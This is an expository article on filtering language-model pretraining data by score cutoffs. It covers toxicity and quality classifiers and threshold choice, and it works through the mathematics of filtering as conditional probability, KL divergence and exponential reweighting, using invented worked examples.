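# Filtering training data by a score cutoff: what it does to a corpus and to the model trained on it

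## How documents are scored and dropped before training

Score-based filtering is a step in preparing text for a language model. A developer gives each document in a large collection a numerical score for quality or toxicity, picks a cutoff, and discards the documents on the wrong side of it. The model trains on the rest. In probability terms, the filtered corpus is the original corpus conditioned on an acceptable score.

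### Pretraining and the raw web

Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model and usually the most expensive. Software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The penalty, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that does come next. It is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss over an enormous amount of text. Reflection, an AI developer, used 23.8 trillion tokens for its Beam model, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). A model generally does well on the kinds of text that are common in its corpus, so the choice of corpus affects what it can do.

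Most of that text comes from the web, and in openly documented corpora mainly from Common Crawl, an archive that has collected pages since 2008. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) puts its size at around 250 billion pages. One recent monthly crawl added 2.14 billion page captures, or 360 tebibytes uncompressed (Common Crawl, *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026). The archive holds only a selection of the web, and as Paris (2026) points out in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, no later filter can recover a page that the crawler never fetched.

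Developers avoid training on an entire raw web crawl because every token costs money to train on and the crawl contains a lot of spam, boilerplate, abuse and repetition. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the Allen Institute for AI prepared the web text for its open model Olmo 3, simple rules cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion. Of the remaining documents, 67% were exact copies of others in the set.

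The Beam report gives token counts for each stage. Reflection started with 245 billion pages, and removing exact copies left 97 billion. It then set aside mathematics, code, science and non-English pages for separate treatment. The remaining general English text shrank like this:

| Stage | Tokens left (trillions) | Removed at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| After exact deduplication and sorting by domain | 100.8 | – |
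| Removal of near-copies | 47.0 | 53.4% |
| Rules | 14.9 | 68.3% |
| Quality classifier | 6.7 | 55.0% |

Unlike the removal of copies, the last two cuts require a judgment about what a text is worth. Together they kept about one token in seven.

### Three kinds of score

Albalak and colleagues describe every selection method as a function that gives each document a number and a mechanism that uses the number to make a decision. Here, s(x) is the score of document x, and higher is better. The simplest mechanism keeps x if s(x) is at or above a threshold t and drops it otherwise.

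The scores that take the least computation come from rules and word lists. *Data Processing for the OpenGPT-X Model Family* (2024) gives typical rules, such as dropping a page if it has fewer than five sentences or if more than half its characters are not letters. A word list produces a yes-or-no score. C4, a widely used cleaned version of Common Crawl, excludes any page that contained a word on a public list of obscenities.

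String matching ignores context. *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones et al., 2024) found many instances of "bitch" in one set of historical newspapers, all referring to dogs or other animals. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), on a Turkish model, reports that most matches for the gambling word "bet" in discarded pages were false, including "Betondan" ("from concrete"). Rules about the shape of a text also discard material worth keeping. Reflection ran a standard set of these rules on the technical web pages it had decided to keep and found that they would have removed 80–88% of the tokens in each of the three technical domains, presumably because code and formulas look so unlike ordinary prose.

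Toxicity classifiers estimate how offensive a text is. The best known is Perspective, from Google's Jigsaw unit, which returns a score between 0 and 1. Its training data were comments from online forums, which annotators had marked for profanity, insults, threats and attacks on identity. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) repeats a common definition of toxicity as language "likely to make someone leave a discussion". Developers apply this standard for conversation to all kinds of web pages. Perspective's score rises with toxicity, so here s(x) is one minus that score.

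Other classifiers grade severity. Arnett and colleagues had a language model grade two million text samples from 0 to 3 on five dimensions, such as religious bias and violence, then used grades from that collection to train a classifier small enough to run at scale. Such grades can be unreliable. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes an audit of a classifier that grades harm from 0 to 5. On a second annotation, 85% of the documents it had graded 3 and 98% of those it had graded 4 received a lower grade. A developer who drops everything graded 3 or higher on that scale is therefore dropping a lot of text that a second annotation would grade lower, though not necessarily as harmless.

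Different filters also flag different text. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran two word lists and two classifiers over the same Common Crawl sentences. Of the sentences that mentioned Central Americans and were flagged by at least one filter, the sexual-vocabulary list flagged 99.3%, one classifier 8.1% and the other 0.4%. Two human annotators judged a sample of 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. The researchers had filled that sample with sentences on which the filters disagreed, so the figure is not a general error rate for filters.

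Quality classifiers are meant to recognise good text, and developers usually build them in one of two ways. The first starts from a reference set, a small collection of text that the developer trusts. Olmo 3's reference set consisted of instruction-and-answer data, chat transcripts and plain-language explanations from a question forum. The developers trained a classifier to tell this material from 30 gigabytes of ordinary web text, and a page's score measures how much more it resembles the reference set than the web text.

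The second way is to have a strong language model rate a sample of pages according to written instructions, then train a much smaller classifier to predict the ratings for the remaining pages. FineWeb-Edu, a public corpus, used ratings of educational value. For Beam, a language model gave keep-or-drop labels to several hundred thousand documents.

Neither method measures quality itself. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) defines quality as usefulness for pretraining, as predicted by a classifier, and calls this a proxy for benchmark performance. Reflection tested two public classifiers and its own on a small set of pages hand-picked to be difficult, measuring how often each ranked a good page above a bad one. Random guessing would score 0.5. The classifier from DCLM, another open corpus project, scored 0.65, FineWeb-Edu's scored 0.52, and Reflection's own scored 0.91.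 Since Reflection also chose the pages and decided which were good, this shows mainly that the three classifiers reflect different ideas of quality.

### From a score to a corpus

Once every document has a score, the developer chooses the threshold t. An absolute threshold is a fixed value on the scoring scale. For instance, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) compares toxicity cutoffs at five values between 0.95 and 0.3. A percentile threshold fixes the share of text to keep, such as the best-scoring tenth, and t is the score that separates that share from the rest.

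With an absolute threshold, the developer does not know in advance how much text will survive. *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023) used a corpus in which a toxicity cutoff of 0.5 removed 2.5% of documents, but the same cutoff on another scale or corpus could remove half. Jigsaw also updated its Perspective API from time to time, so a score of 0.5 did not always mean the same thing. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) calls Perspective the de facto standard for measuring toxicity in research, and Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says the service ends on December 31, 2026. After that, nobody will be able to score new text on the scale that published Perspective cutoffs refer to.

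A percentile threshold makes the volume of text kept predictable, but a threshold that keeps the top tenth will do so even when the whole collection is poor. The result also depends on which pages are ranked together. In a single ranking over the whole web, a topic whose pages tend to score low can lose most of its text. For Olmo 3, the developers sorted pages into 24 topics and computed percentiles within each, so a page about sport was ranked only against others on that topic.

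A more systematic way to choose the cutoff t is to have people or a strong model label a sample, then compute precision (the share of dropped text that should have been dropped) and recall (the share of bad text that the filter dropped) at each candidate value. A stricter cutoff usually raises recall and lowers precision. Reflection used a different measure for its rules: the rise in the average rating of the retained text, divided by the fraction of tokens removed. Removing text at random scores zero on this measure. Reflection's staff also looked at the text each leading rule would remove before adopting it, and sometimes moved the threshold as a result.

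The retention rate, α, is the share of documents or tokens that pass the cutoff. The two shares can differ widely, because a filter that mostly removes short pages drops many documents but few tokens.

Discarding documents often leaves fewer tokens than the training run needs. Suppose the pool holds N tokens, the filter keeps a fraction α of them, and the run needs D. Each retained token must then appear D/(αN) times on average. With a pool of one trillion tokens and a run of 250 billion, keeping the top quarter means one pass through the data (one epoch), keeping the top tenth means two and a half, and keeping the top twentieth means five. Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which up to four passes over the same data did almost no harm compared with fresh text, with diminishing returns beyond that. So a strict cutoff has a downside even if the score is perfect, and its size depends on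 how long the run is. In Beam's final mixture, 5.5 trillion distinct tokens of English web text supplied 8.3 trillion tokens of training, about one and a half passes.

Both Reflection and the Olmo developers repeated their highest-scoring pages more often than pages that only just passed, which is a step from a plain cutoff towards weighting pages by score.

### Documents, passages and tokens

Filters usually score whole documents, which works badly for long pages. Suppose a page divides into twenty passages of equal length, nineteen with a toxicity score of 0.05 and one with a score of 0.9. The average is 0.09, so the page passes any cutoff in common use and the toxic passage stays in the corpus.

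*Adding Instructions during Pretraining* reports a small test in which Perspective scored ten documents whole and then in pieces. One document of 9,917 characters scored 0.085 whole, but its average score was 0.205 when split into 2,000-character pieces and 0.243 when split into 5,000-character pieces. The order of the ten documents also changed, so a percentile cutoff would have dropped different ones. Ten documents is a small sample, but it is enough to show that a toxicity score depends on how the text is split as well as on the text itself. Training software also often splits long documents, so the piece a model trains on may be much more or less toxic than the document's score suggests.

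One remedy is to score short passages separately and use the highest score for the whole document. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) did this in *Towards Safer Pretraining* when they tested Perspective on full web pages. They cut each page into 500-character chunks and counted the page as toxic if its highest-scoring chunk was above 0.4. Perspective still caught only 51% of the pages that their experts had marked as toxic, partly because it wasn't built to detect several of the harms on their list, such as misinformation. Using the highest score also makes longer pages more likely to be counted as toxic, because they have more chunks that could score above the cutoff.

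Sentence-level rules delete a line and leave the rest of the page. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter individual tokens, because unwanted text often sits inside otherwise harmless documents. Loss masking keeps the unwanted tokens in the text as context but doesn't train the model to predict them. Removal also replaces them with a neutral placeholder, so the model never receives them as input. Both methods still train the model on the surrounding tokens, which would be lost if the whole document were dropped.

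### One post and four thresholds

In an invented example with invented scores, a woman writes on a support forum about the night her brother overdosed. She describes what he had taken, the colour of his lips, and how the first dose of naloxone (a drug that reverses opioid overdoses) did nothing but the second worked. She spends one paragraph swearing at his dealer and at herself, and ends by telling other families to keep two doses in the house. The post is 3,000 characters long and poorly spelled.

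A toxicity filter splits the post into six chunks, which score 0.15, 0.10, 0.20, 0.78, 0.12 and 0.15. If the filter uses the highest score, the post survives a cutoff of 0.9 but fails a cutoff of 0.5. If it uses the average, 0.25, the post survives both. The 0.78 comes from the swearing. The mentions of drugs barely affect the score because the classifier was trained on insults and threats. Mendu and colleagues would sort such a page by its intent. Their scheme labels addiction-recovery resources "topical", which it keeps, and instructions for substance abuse "toxic". A single toxicity score can't show that difference, and a calm, polite guide to taking more of the drug might well score lower than this post.

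A quality filter built on a reference set of tidy explanations then scores the post above 62% of the pool. The post passes if the developer keeps the top 45% and fails if the developer keeps only the top 10%. With the 10% cutoff, the training run may need extra passes over the remaining documents, in which case it would repeat a better-written document instead of using the post.

The post has to pass both filters, so only the combination of two loose cutoffs keeps it. A clinic's page on naloxone would probably pass under all four combinations. The corpus would then still cover overdose but contain fewer first-hand accounts of it, and a model trained on it might be able to define naloxone yet respond badly to a frightened relative's message. Experiments are needed to determine whether real models show such gaps, how much text a given cutoff removes, and which topics and kinds of writer are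 most affected. A developer could also keep the post and give it less weight, though it is not obvious that this would produce a better model than dropping it.

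## Filtering as conditional probability

Suppose a pool holds a million documents, and a filter keeps the 100,000 that score at or above a threshold. In a random draw from the whole pool, each document has a one-in-a-million chance of being picked. In a random draw from the retained corpus, the chance is one in 100,000 for a document that passed and zero for one that failed. The filter multiplies the probability of every surviving document by ten, whether it passed easily or barely.

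To put this in general terms, let p(x) be the probability of document x in the base distribution, before filtering. Let A be the acceptable event, s(x) ≥ t, and let α be its probability, which is the retention rate. The conditional probability of x given A is the probability that both occur, divided by the probability of A. If x passes, picking x already implies A, so the numerator is p(x). If x fails, the two can't occur together and the numerator is zero. Writing 1[s(x) ≥ t] for a quantity that is 1 when the document passes and 0 when it fails,

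p_A(x) = p(x) · 1[s(x) ≥ t] / α.

Dividing by α makes the surviving probabilities add up to one again. Dividing them all by the same number keeps the ratios between them unchanged. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, uses the term "filtered model" for the equivalent distribution over a language model's outputs, where a checker marks each output right or wrong. In the paper's toy example, five possible outputs have probabilities 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and only the first three are valid. Filtering changes these probabilities to 0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0 and 0.

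The formula also covers cutoffs that vary by topic, like those for Olmo 3. A is then the event that a document reaches the threshold for its own topic. The formula also works when each document has only some probability of satisfying A. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) uses Bayes' rule to condition text on being inoffensive, which weights each text by its probability of being inoffensive. A developer could do the same by giving a document that is 70% likely to be inoffensive a 70% chance of being kept, whereas a hard cutoff rounds all such probabilities to zero or one.

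### A cutoff as the limit of a tilt

A tilt multiplies the base distribution by a weight and rescales the result so that it sums to one. Take the weight exp(1_A(x)/β), where 1_A(x) is 1 for an acceptable document and 0 for a rejected one, and β is a positive number that the developer chooses. Acceptable documents get the weight e^(1/β) and rejected documents get the weight 1. The average weight is Z = α·e^(1/β) + (1 − α), so the tilted distribution is

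p_β(x) = p(x) · e^(1/β) / Z if x is acceptable, and p(x) / Z if it is not.

As β approaches zero, e^(1/β) grows without limit, and 1 − α becomes negligible next to α·e^(1/β). The probability of an acceptable document therefore tends to p(x)/α and that of a rejected document tends to zero, so the distribution converges to p_A.

At any β above zero, some rejected text stays in. Its share of the tilted corpus is (1 − α)/Z:

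| Retention rate α | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27% | 12% | 0.67% | 0.0045% |
| 10% | 77% | 55% | 5.7% | 0.041% |
| 1% | 97% | 93% | 40% | 0.45% |

The same β can be strict for one corpus and lax for another. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), a paper on how reasoning models follow hints, proves that a tilt on a yes-or-no event adds a constant to the event's log-odds and leaves the proportions within each class unchanged. Here the constant is 1/β, so β = 0.2 multiplies the odds that a document is acceptable by e^5, or about 148. A corpus that starts at even odds ends up at 148 to 1, but one that starts at 1 to 99 reaches only about 3 to 2.

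For this reason Dymetman prefers to fix the acceptable share μ and calculate β from it, using 1/β = log(μ/(1 − μ)) + log((1 − α)/α). A target of 90% acceptable text requires a β of 0.45 if half the base distribution is acceptable and 0.23 if a tenth is. No positive β reaches 100%. *ReDraft, Don't Just Distill* (2026) makes this point about training a model towards correct answers. Blanke, Shamekh and colleagues prove a similar result for penalties on simulations that break physical laws in *Strictly Constrained Generative Modeling via Split Augmented Langevin Sampling* (2025).

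The tilt on 1_A gives every document that passes the cutoff the same weight. Developers who use exponential weights usually apply them to the graded score s(x) instead, so that good documents also get more weight than mediocre ones.

### The smallest change that removes the rejected text

Many distributions exclude all the rejected text. One of them puts all its probability on a single acceptable page. Among all these distributions, p_A is the closest to the original, if KL divergence measures closeness. For two distributions q and p,

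KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) · log(q(x)/p(x)),

where the sum runs over the documents that q can produce. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

For the proof, take any q that gives probability only to acceptable documents. For every such document, p(x) = α · p_A(x). Substituting this into the definition gives

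KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) · log(q(x)/(α · p_A(x))) = KL(q‖p_A) + log(1/α).

The term log(1/α) is the same for every q, so the only way to make the total smaller is to reduce KL(q‖p_A). That reaches its minimum, zero, when q = p_A and for no other q. The smallest possible divergence is therefore

KL(p_A‖p) = log(1/α) = −log α.

Dymetman gives this proof, and *Probabilistic Management of OCR Data using an RDBMS* (2011) has an equivalent one for a database that stores the possible readings of scanned text. Blanke and colleagues omit the logarithm in their corresponding proof, so their minimum is the probability of the event itself. This error doesn't change which distribution is closest, and the correct value appears later in the same appendix. As a check, a filter with α = 1 keeps everything and changes nothing, so the divergence must be 0, which equals −log 1.

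| Retention rate | Factor by which each survivor's probability grows | KL(p_A‖p), nats per document |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 10 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 100 | 4.61 |

In the toy example with five outputs, the filtered distribution is 0.69 nats from the original. A distribution that gave the three valid outputs equal probabilities would be 0.75 nats away, and one that put all its probability on the first output would be 2.30 nats away.

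The fractions kept by successive filters multiply, so their negative logs add. Beam's rules kept about 32% of the tokens that reached them, and its quality classifier kept 45% of the remaining tokens. That is 1.15 nats plus 0.80 nats, or 1.95 nats, which is −log of the one token in seven that survived both. The order of the filters doesn't affect the final corpus when the thresholds are absolute, but it can when they are percentiles, because the earlier filter changes the pool in which the later one ranks documents.

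p_A is closest to the original distribution only among distributions that exclude everything outside A. If the classifier has drawn A badly, p_A keeps that mistake. The divergence, −log α, also depends only on how much text the filter removes, not on which text. Suppose a developer kept only the documents whose checksum ended in a particular digit, a tenth of the corpus. The divergence would be 2.30 nats, as it is for any filter that keeps a tenth, but the mix of topics and styles would hardly change.

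*A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) studies a more general version of this problem, in which a pretrained model must meet stated constraints while staying as close as possible to the original in KL divergence. The constraints can be pointwise, applying to every text ("every output is about sport"), or distributional, applying to the collection as a whole ("half the outputs mention a female character"). In general, the closest distribution is the original multiplied by an exponential weight for each constraint, then rescaled to sum to 1. When every constraint is pointwise, any text that meets them all has the value 1 on every feature, so the exponential is the same constant for all such texts and cancels in the rescaling. That leaves the original distribution times a yes-or-no indicator, which after rescaling is p_A.

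A score cutoff is a pointwise constraint, so it can't guarantee a collective property, such as 2% of the corpus being medical text. Requiring 90% of the text to be acceptable is a distributional constraint, and the distribution closest to the base that satisfies it is the tilt on 1_A with a finite β. If a tenth of the base distribution is acceptable, Dymetman's formula gives a KL divergence from the base of 1.76 nats for reaching 90%, compared with 2.30 for reaching 100%.

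### How a cutoff changes the share of a topic

Bayes' rule gives the new share of any topic T directly:

P(T | A) = P(T) · P(A | T) / α.

A topic's share of the filtered corpus is its original share times its pass rate, divided by the overall pass rate. Suppose 90% of all documents pass, but only 40% pass in a topic that makes up 2% of the pool. The topic's new share is 0.02 × 0.40 / 0.90, or 0.89%. It has lost 60% of its documents and 56% of its share. The combined share of the other topics barely changes, since their average pass rate is 91%, close to the overall 90%.

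The factor by which a topic's share changes depends only on the ratio of its pass rate to α. If a filter keeps 10% of the pool and a topic has a 4% pass rate, the topic's share would shrink slightly more, from 2% to 0.8%. If every topic has the same pass rate, no share changes. The Olmo 3 developers ranked within topics, which leaves the shares unchanged if the filter keeps the same percentage of each topic.

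No topic's pass rate can exceed 100%, so filtering can't multiply a topic's share of the corpus by more than 1/α. When 90% of the pool passes, that limit is 1.11, so a 2% topic can rise to 2.2% at most, though it can also fall to zero. When 1% passes, the limit is 100, so a strict filter can turn a minor kind of page into most of the corpus.

The share determines how much of the topic a model sees in a run of fixed length. If the percentages in the first example are percentages of tokens, the pool holds a trillion tokens, and the run uses 500 billion, then the filter reduces the number of training tokens from the topic from about 10 billion to about 4.4 billion. Those 4.4 billion are drawn from the 8 billion topic tokens that survived the filter.

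The formula works for any property of a document, including properties that vary within a topic. In another invented example, the 2% topic is drug overdose. Half of its pages are first-hand accounts, of which 10% pass, and half are clinic pages, of which 70% pass. The topic's pass rate is still 40%, but first-hand accounts fall from 50% of the topic to 12.5%, and from 1% of the corpus to 0.11%. Counting only overdose pages would miss most of that change.

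### What training on the retained text aims for

So far the formulas describe a corpus. Training links them to the model by way of the loss. Let m(x) be the probability that a model gives to a whole document, which is the product of its probabilities for the successive tokens. The document's total loss is −log m(x), an objective that Korbak writes out for language models in general. Averaged over the retained corpus, it is

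Σ p_A(x) · (−log m(x)) = H(p_A) + KL(p_A‖m).

H(p_A) is the entropy of the retained text, the loss that even a perfect model of that text would have. It doesn't depend on the model, so lowering the loss is the same as lowering KL(p_A‖m), as Khalifa and colleagues note for any target distribution. Minimizing this loss is maximum likelihood training, which leads to m = p_A given unlimited data and a flexible enough model.

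With the distributions in this order, KL(p_A‖m) averages over acceptable documents only, so putting probability on rejected text increases it only by leaving less for acceptable text. Suppose a model gives acceptable documents the right relative probabilities but reserves a share ε of its total probability for rejected ones. Then KL(p_A‖m) is −log(1 − ε), about 0.01 nats per document when ε is 1% and 0.11 when it is 10%. This is tiny compared with the 2,000-nat total loss of a thousand-token document with an average loss of 2 nats per token. Filtering works mainly because a model trained from scratch never learns from the rejected text, rather than because the training loss penalizes producing it.

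A second toy example in Dymetman's paper shows how far a model can remain from p_A even when the filter is perfect. Each output is a sequence of three tokens, each with three possible values, and is valid if its first and last tokens match. The base model produces valid sequences about 35% of the time. A simpler model predicts each token only from the one before it, so it can't compare the last token with the first. Maximum likelihood training on unlimited filtered data would give the version of this simpler model with the lowest possible KL(p_A‖m), but that version produces valid sequences only about 39% of the time. Large language models don't have this limitation because they can use thousands of earlier tokens, but Dymetman cites proofs that for some simple yes-or-no rules no token-by-token model can match the filtered distribution exactly.

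### How a cutoff changes the next token

A language model works token by token, and Bayes' rule applies at each step too. Let u be the text so far and v a possible next token. Then

P(v | u, A) = P(v and A | u) / P(A | u) = P(v | u) · P(A | u, v) / P(A | u).

Here P(A | u) is the probability that a document beginning with u will be acceptable once complete, and P(A | u, v) is the same probability after v has been added. Filtering makes a token more probable if it raises the document's chance of passing, and less probable if it lowers that chance. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves this formula for text that has to follow a formal grammar, and identifies it with the Doob h-transform from probability theory.

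The change reaches prefixes that contain nothing objectionable. Take the opening "Then she told him to", with these invented numbers:

| Next token | Old probability | Chance that the document passes | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "leave" | 60% | 95% | 64.0% |
| "shut" | 10% | 50% | 5.6% |
| any other | 30% | 90% | 30.3% |

Overall, 89% of the documents with this opening pass. "Shut" loses almost half its probability because stories in which it appears here are more likely to turn abusive later. No filter would flag the word itself, which often leads to "the door".

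Filtering can't raise a token's probability by more than a factor of 1/P(A | u), where P(A | u) is the probability that a document beginning with the prefix u passes the filter. If documents with that prefix nearly always pass, most predictions barely change, and the only large changes are drops in the probability of tokens that make a document likely to fail. A strict quality cutoff can have a larger effect. If only a tenth of the documents with an ordinary opening pass, the relative probabilities of a tidy phrase and a clumsy one can change a lot.

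Over a whole surviving document, the factors P(A | u, v)/P(A | u) multiply to 1/α, because each numerator cancels the next denominator. Their logarithms therefore add up to −log α, the divergence from the earlier proof. At 1% retention, this total is 4.61 nats, or 0.0046 nats per token on average in a document of a thousand tokens. Most of it falls on the few tokens that reveal whether the document is likely to pass.

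Training on a filtered corpus differs from training on everything and then blocking bad tokens when the model writes. Suppose two opening tokens are equally likely, and 10% of documents pass the filter after one of them and 90% after the other. Blocking would allow both tokens, since either can lead to a document that passes, so each would keep a probability of 50%. In the filtered corpus, their probabilities are 10% and 90%. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) describes this distortion in software that forces a model to follow a grammar. In its example, 17 valid strings start out equally likely, and blocking invalid tokens one at a time makes their probabilities unequal. *Attention Meets Reachability* shows that blocking gives the right next-token probabilities only when every permitted token leaves the same chance of a valid ending.

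The formula is undefined when P(A | u) is zero. If a toxicity filter scores each document by its highest-scoring chunk, a document that opens with a long enough burst of abuse fails regardless of what follows. No retained document begins that way, so p_A does not define a next-token distribution after such a prefix. Deployed models still receive such prefixes, for example when someone pastes in an abusive message and asks for help with a reply.

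### Text that the filter removed

This gap also appears in the reverse divergence, KL(p‖p_A), which averages log(p(x)/p_A(x)) over the original corpus. For a removed document, p(x) is positive and p_A(x) is zero, so the ratio and the average are both infinite. If a filter removes documents that make up a millionth of the base distribution, KL(p_A‖p) is about a millionth of a nat, while KL(p‖p_A) is infinite. A model that matched p_A exactly would assign removed text zero probability and have infinite loss on it.

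Trained networks still give every possible document some probability, including the removed ones. This is partly because the last step of a standard language model uses an exponential, which is never exactly zero, to turn a number for each token into a probability. The loss on removed text is therefore finite.

A more important reason is that a training corpus is a finite sample, so it also lacks nearly all the acceptable documents that anyone could write. To be useful on new acceptable text, a model has to generalize from its training data and give some probability to documents it has never seen. The retained corpus doesn't show which missing documents the filter removed and which ones nobody wrote.

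An n-gram model estimates the next token by counting how often it followed the previous few tokens in the corpus. Without smoothing, the model gives a probability of zero to any sequence with a count of zero. *A Frustratingly Simple Decoding Method for Neural Text Generation* (2023) explains that such models are often smoothed to improve generalisation. A neural network uses the same parameters for every context, so what it learns in one context carries over to others. If a filter drops a mother's or sister's account of an overdose but keeps a clinic's page on naloxone, the network still learns the drug's name and purpose from that page. It can learn how people swear at themselves only from other text that passed the filter.

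*Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (2024) studies this kind of generalisation in artificial languages, where the rules are known exactly. The training strings follow every rule of the language, while the test prompts break some of them and so have zero probability under the training distribution. If the model's completion still follows the other rules, the model has extrapolated them. The paper cites earlier findings that Transformers can extrapolate much better than chance on some artificial grammars. These findings are evidence that a network's behaviour can remain orderly outside its training distribution, though the rules of a toy grammar are much simpler than the difference between insulting someone and quoting an insult.

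A low loss on the retained corpus doesn't determine how a model will treat removed text. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that models can behave very differently even when the KL divergence between them is zero or almost zero and their test loss is therefore equivalent. Two networks could fit the same filtered corpus equally well, yet one might help with a reply to the abusive message while the other continued the abuse.

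## Hard cutoffs and exponential weights compared mathematically

A developer who weights documents by their score, instead of dropping the low-scoring ones, never gives a document zero probability. In exponential reweighting, document x gets the weight exp(s(x)/β), so a fixed rise in score always multiplies the weight by the same factor. Both methods change the base distribution p as little as possible in KL divergence, but they meet different requirements:

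- **Cutoff:** minimise KL(q‖p) over all distributions q that give no probability to documents scoring below t.
- **Exponential tilt:** minimise KL(q‖p) over all distributions q whose average score is m.

The conditional distribution p_A solves the cutoff problem, by the proof in the previous section. The proof for the tilt is almost as short. Let Z be the average of exp(s(x)/β) over the base distribution, let p*(x) = p(x) · exp(s(x)/β)/Z, and choose β so that p* has the average score m. For any other q with that average, log(q/p) = log(q/p*) + s/β − log Z. Averaging both sides over q gives

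KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖p*) + m/β − log Z.

The last two terms are the same for every q that meets the requirement, so the total is smallest when KL(q‖p*) is zero, which happens only at q = p*. The minimum total for an average of m is m/β − log Z.

Dymetman (2026) derives this result in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, and also shows that p* is the distribution that maximises the average score minus β times the KL divergence. β is therefore the smallest rise in average score for which the developer would accept one more nat of divergence. At β = 0.5, the score must rise by at least 0.5.

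### A worked example with normal scores

Suppose scores follow a standard normal distribution. Keeping the top 10% puts the cutoff at 1.28. The average score of the retained documents is then 1.755, which is the height of the bell curve at the cutoff (0.1755) divided by the fraction kept (0.1). The KL divergence of the retained distribution from the original is −log 0.1, or 2.30 nats.

Multiplying a standard normal curve by exp(s/β) and rescaling it shifts the curve right by 1/β without changing its width. To match the cutoff's average score of 1.755, the tilt therefore needs β = 1/1.755, or about 0.57. Here log Z is 1.755²/2, so the KL divergence from the original distribution is 1.755² − 1.755²/2, or 1.54 nats. About 32% of the tilted distribution lies below 1.28, in documents that the cutoff would remove.

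The tilt changes the distribution less, but it relies on fewer documents, as measured by effective sample size. *Importance Sampling* (Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues, 2015) defines this as the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. If k documents have equal weight and the rest have none, the result is k, so a cutoff that keeps 10% of the corpus has an effective sample size of 10%. For the tilt, it is exp(−1.755²), or about 4.6%. In a pool of a million documents, the effective sample size is 100,000 for the cutoff and about 46,000 for the tilt.

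| | Top 10% | Exponential tilt |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 1.755 | 1.755 |
| KL divergence from the base, nats | 2.30 | 1.54 |
| Effective sample size, share of corpus | 10% | 4.6% |
| Mass from documents scoring below 1.28 | 0% | 32% |

The weights themselves explain the difference. Here they are as multiples of the average weight:

| Score | Share of documents above it | Weight under the cutoff | Weight under the tilt |
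|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 16% | 0 | 1.24 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 10 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 10 | 41 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 10 | 240 |

Documents above a score of 3 make up 0.13% of the corpus but about 11% of the tilted distribution. Effective sample size depends on the average squared weight, which a few very large weights can dominate. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the weight, which reduces the influence of those large weights, as Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond exponential tilting*, a paper on simulating rare events.

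By the proof above, no scheme reaches a given average score with a smaller divergence than the tilt. A cutoff has the largest possible effective sample size for its divergence. Agapiou and colleagues give an inequality that implies that the effective sample size, as a share of the corpus, can't exceed exp(−KL), and a cutoff reaches that limit because all its survivors have equal weight. With normal scores, the tilt's share is only exp(−2·KL). At the cutoff's divergence of 2.30 nats, the tilt raises the average score to 2.15, but its effective sample size falls to 1%. At the cutoff's effective sample size of 10%, the tilt reaches an average of only 1.52.

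For a given average score, a ramp has a larger effective sample size than a hard cutoff, exponential weights or any other weighting. Its weight is zero up to some score and then rises in a straight line. Let w = max(0, a + b·s) be the ramp, scaled to average 1, and let v be any other set of nonnegative weights with the same average weight and the same average score m. Since w is never below a + b·s, the average of v·w is at least a + b·m, which is the average of w². The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then implies that the average of v² is at least as large as the average of w². In the normal example, the ramp starts at a score of 0.79, so it drops 79% of the documents. It diverges from the original corpus by about 1.87 nats and has an effective sample size of 12.7%.

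Effective sample size describes how precisely a weighted corpus estimates averages. For any quantity between −1 and 1, Agapiou and colleagues bound the mean squared error of the estimated average at roughly 4 divided by the effective sample size when the corpus is large. Effective sample size doesn't measure how good a model the corpus will produce. Two near-identical pages count as two documents, and a developer with far more text than the run needs may not care about losing half of that text.

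### How the distribution of scores changes the comparison

Normal scores have no maximum, so the tilt can always give a few documents very large weights. The problem gets worse when high scores are more common than under a normal curve. Suppose scores follow an exponential distribution with mean 1. A cutoff at 1 keeps 37% of documents and doubles the average score, with a divergence of 1 nat from the original distribution. A tilt with β = 2 also doubles the average, with a divergence of only 0.31 nats, but its average squared weight is infinite. As the corpus grows, the effective sample size as a share of the corpus falls towards zero. Li and colleagues give a similar example, in which the divergence is finite but the variance of the weighted estimate is not.

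An upper limit on the score prevents this, because no document's weight can then exceed the weight at the limit. Percentile ranks have such a limit and are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Keeping the top tenth gives an average rank of 0.95. A tilt with β = 0.05 reaches the same average at 2.00 nats, compared with 2.30 for the hard cutoff. Its effective sample size is also 10%, and only 13.5% of its mass comes from below the cutoff. A developer worried about extreme weights can therefore tilt on ranks instead of raw scores, though ranks discard how far apart the documents' scores are.

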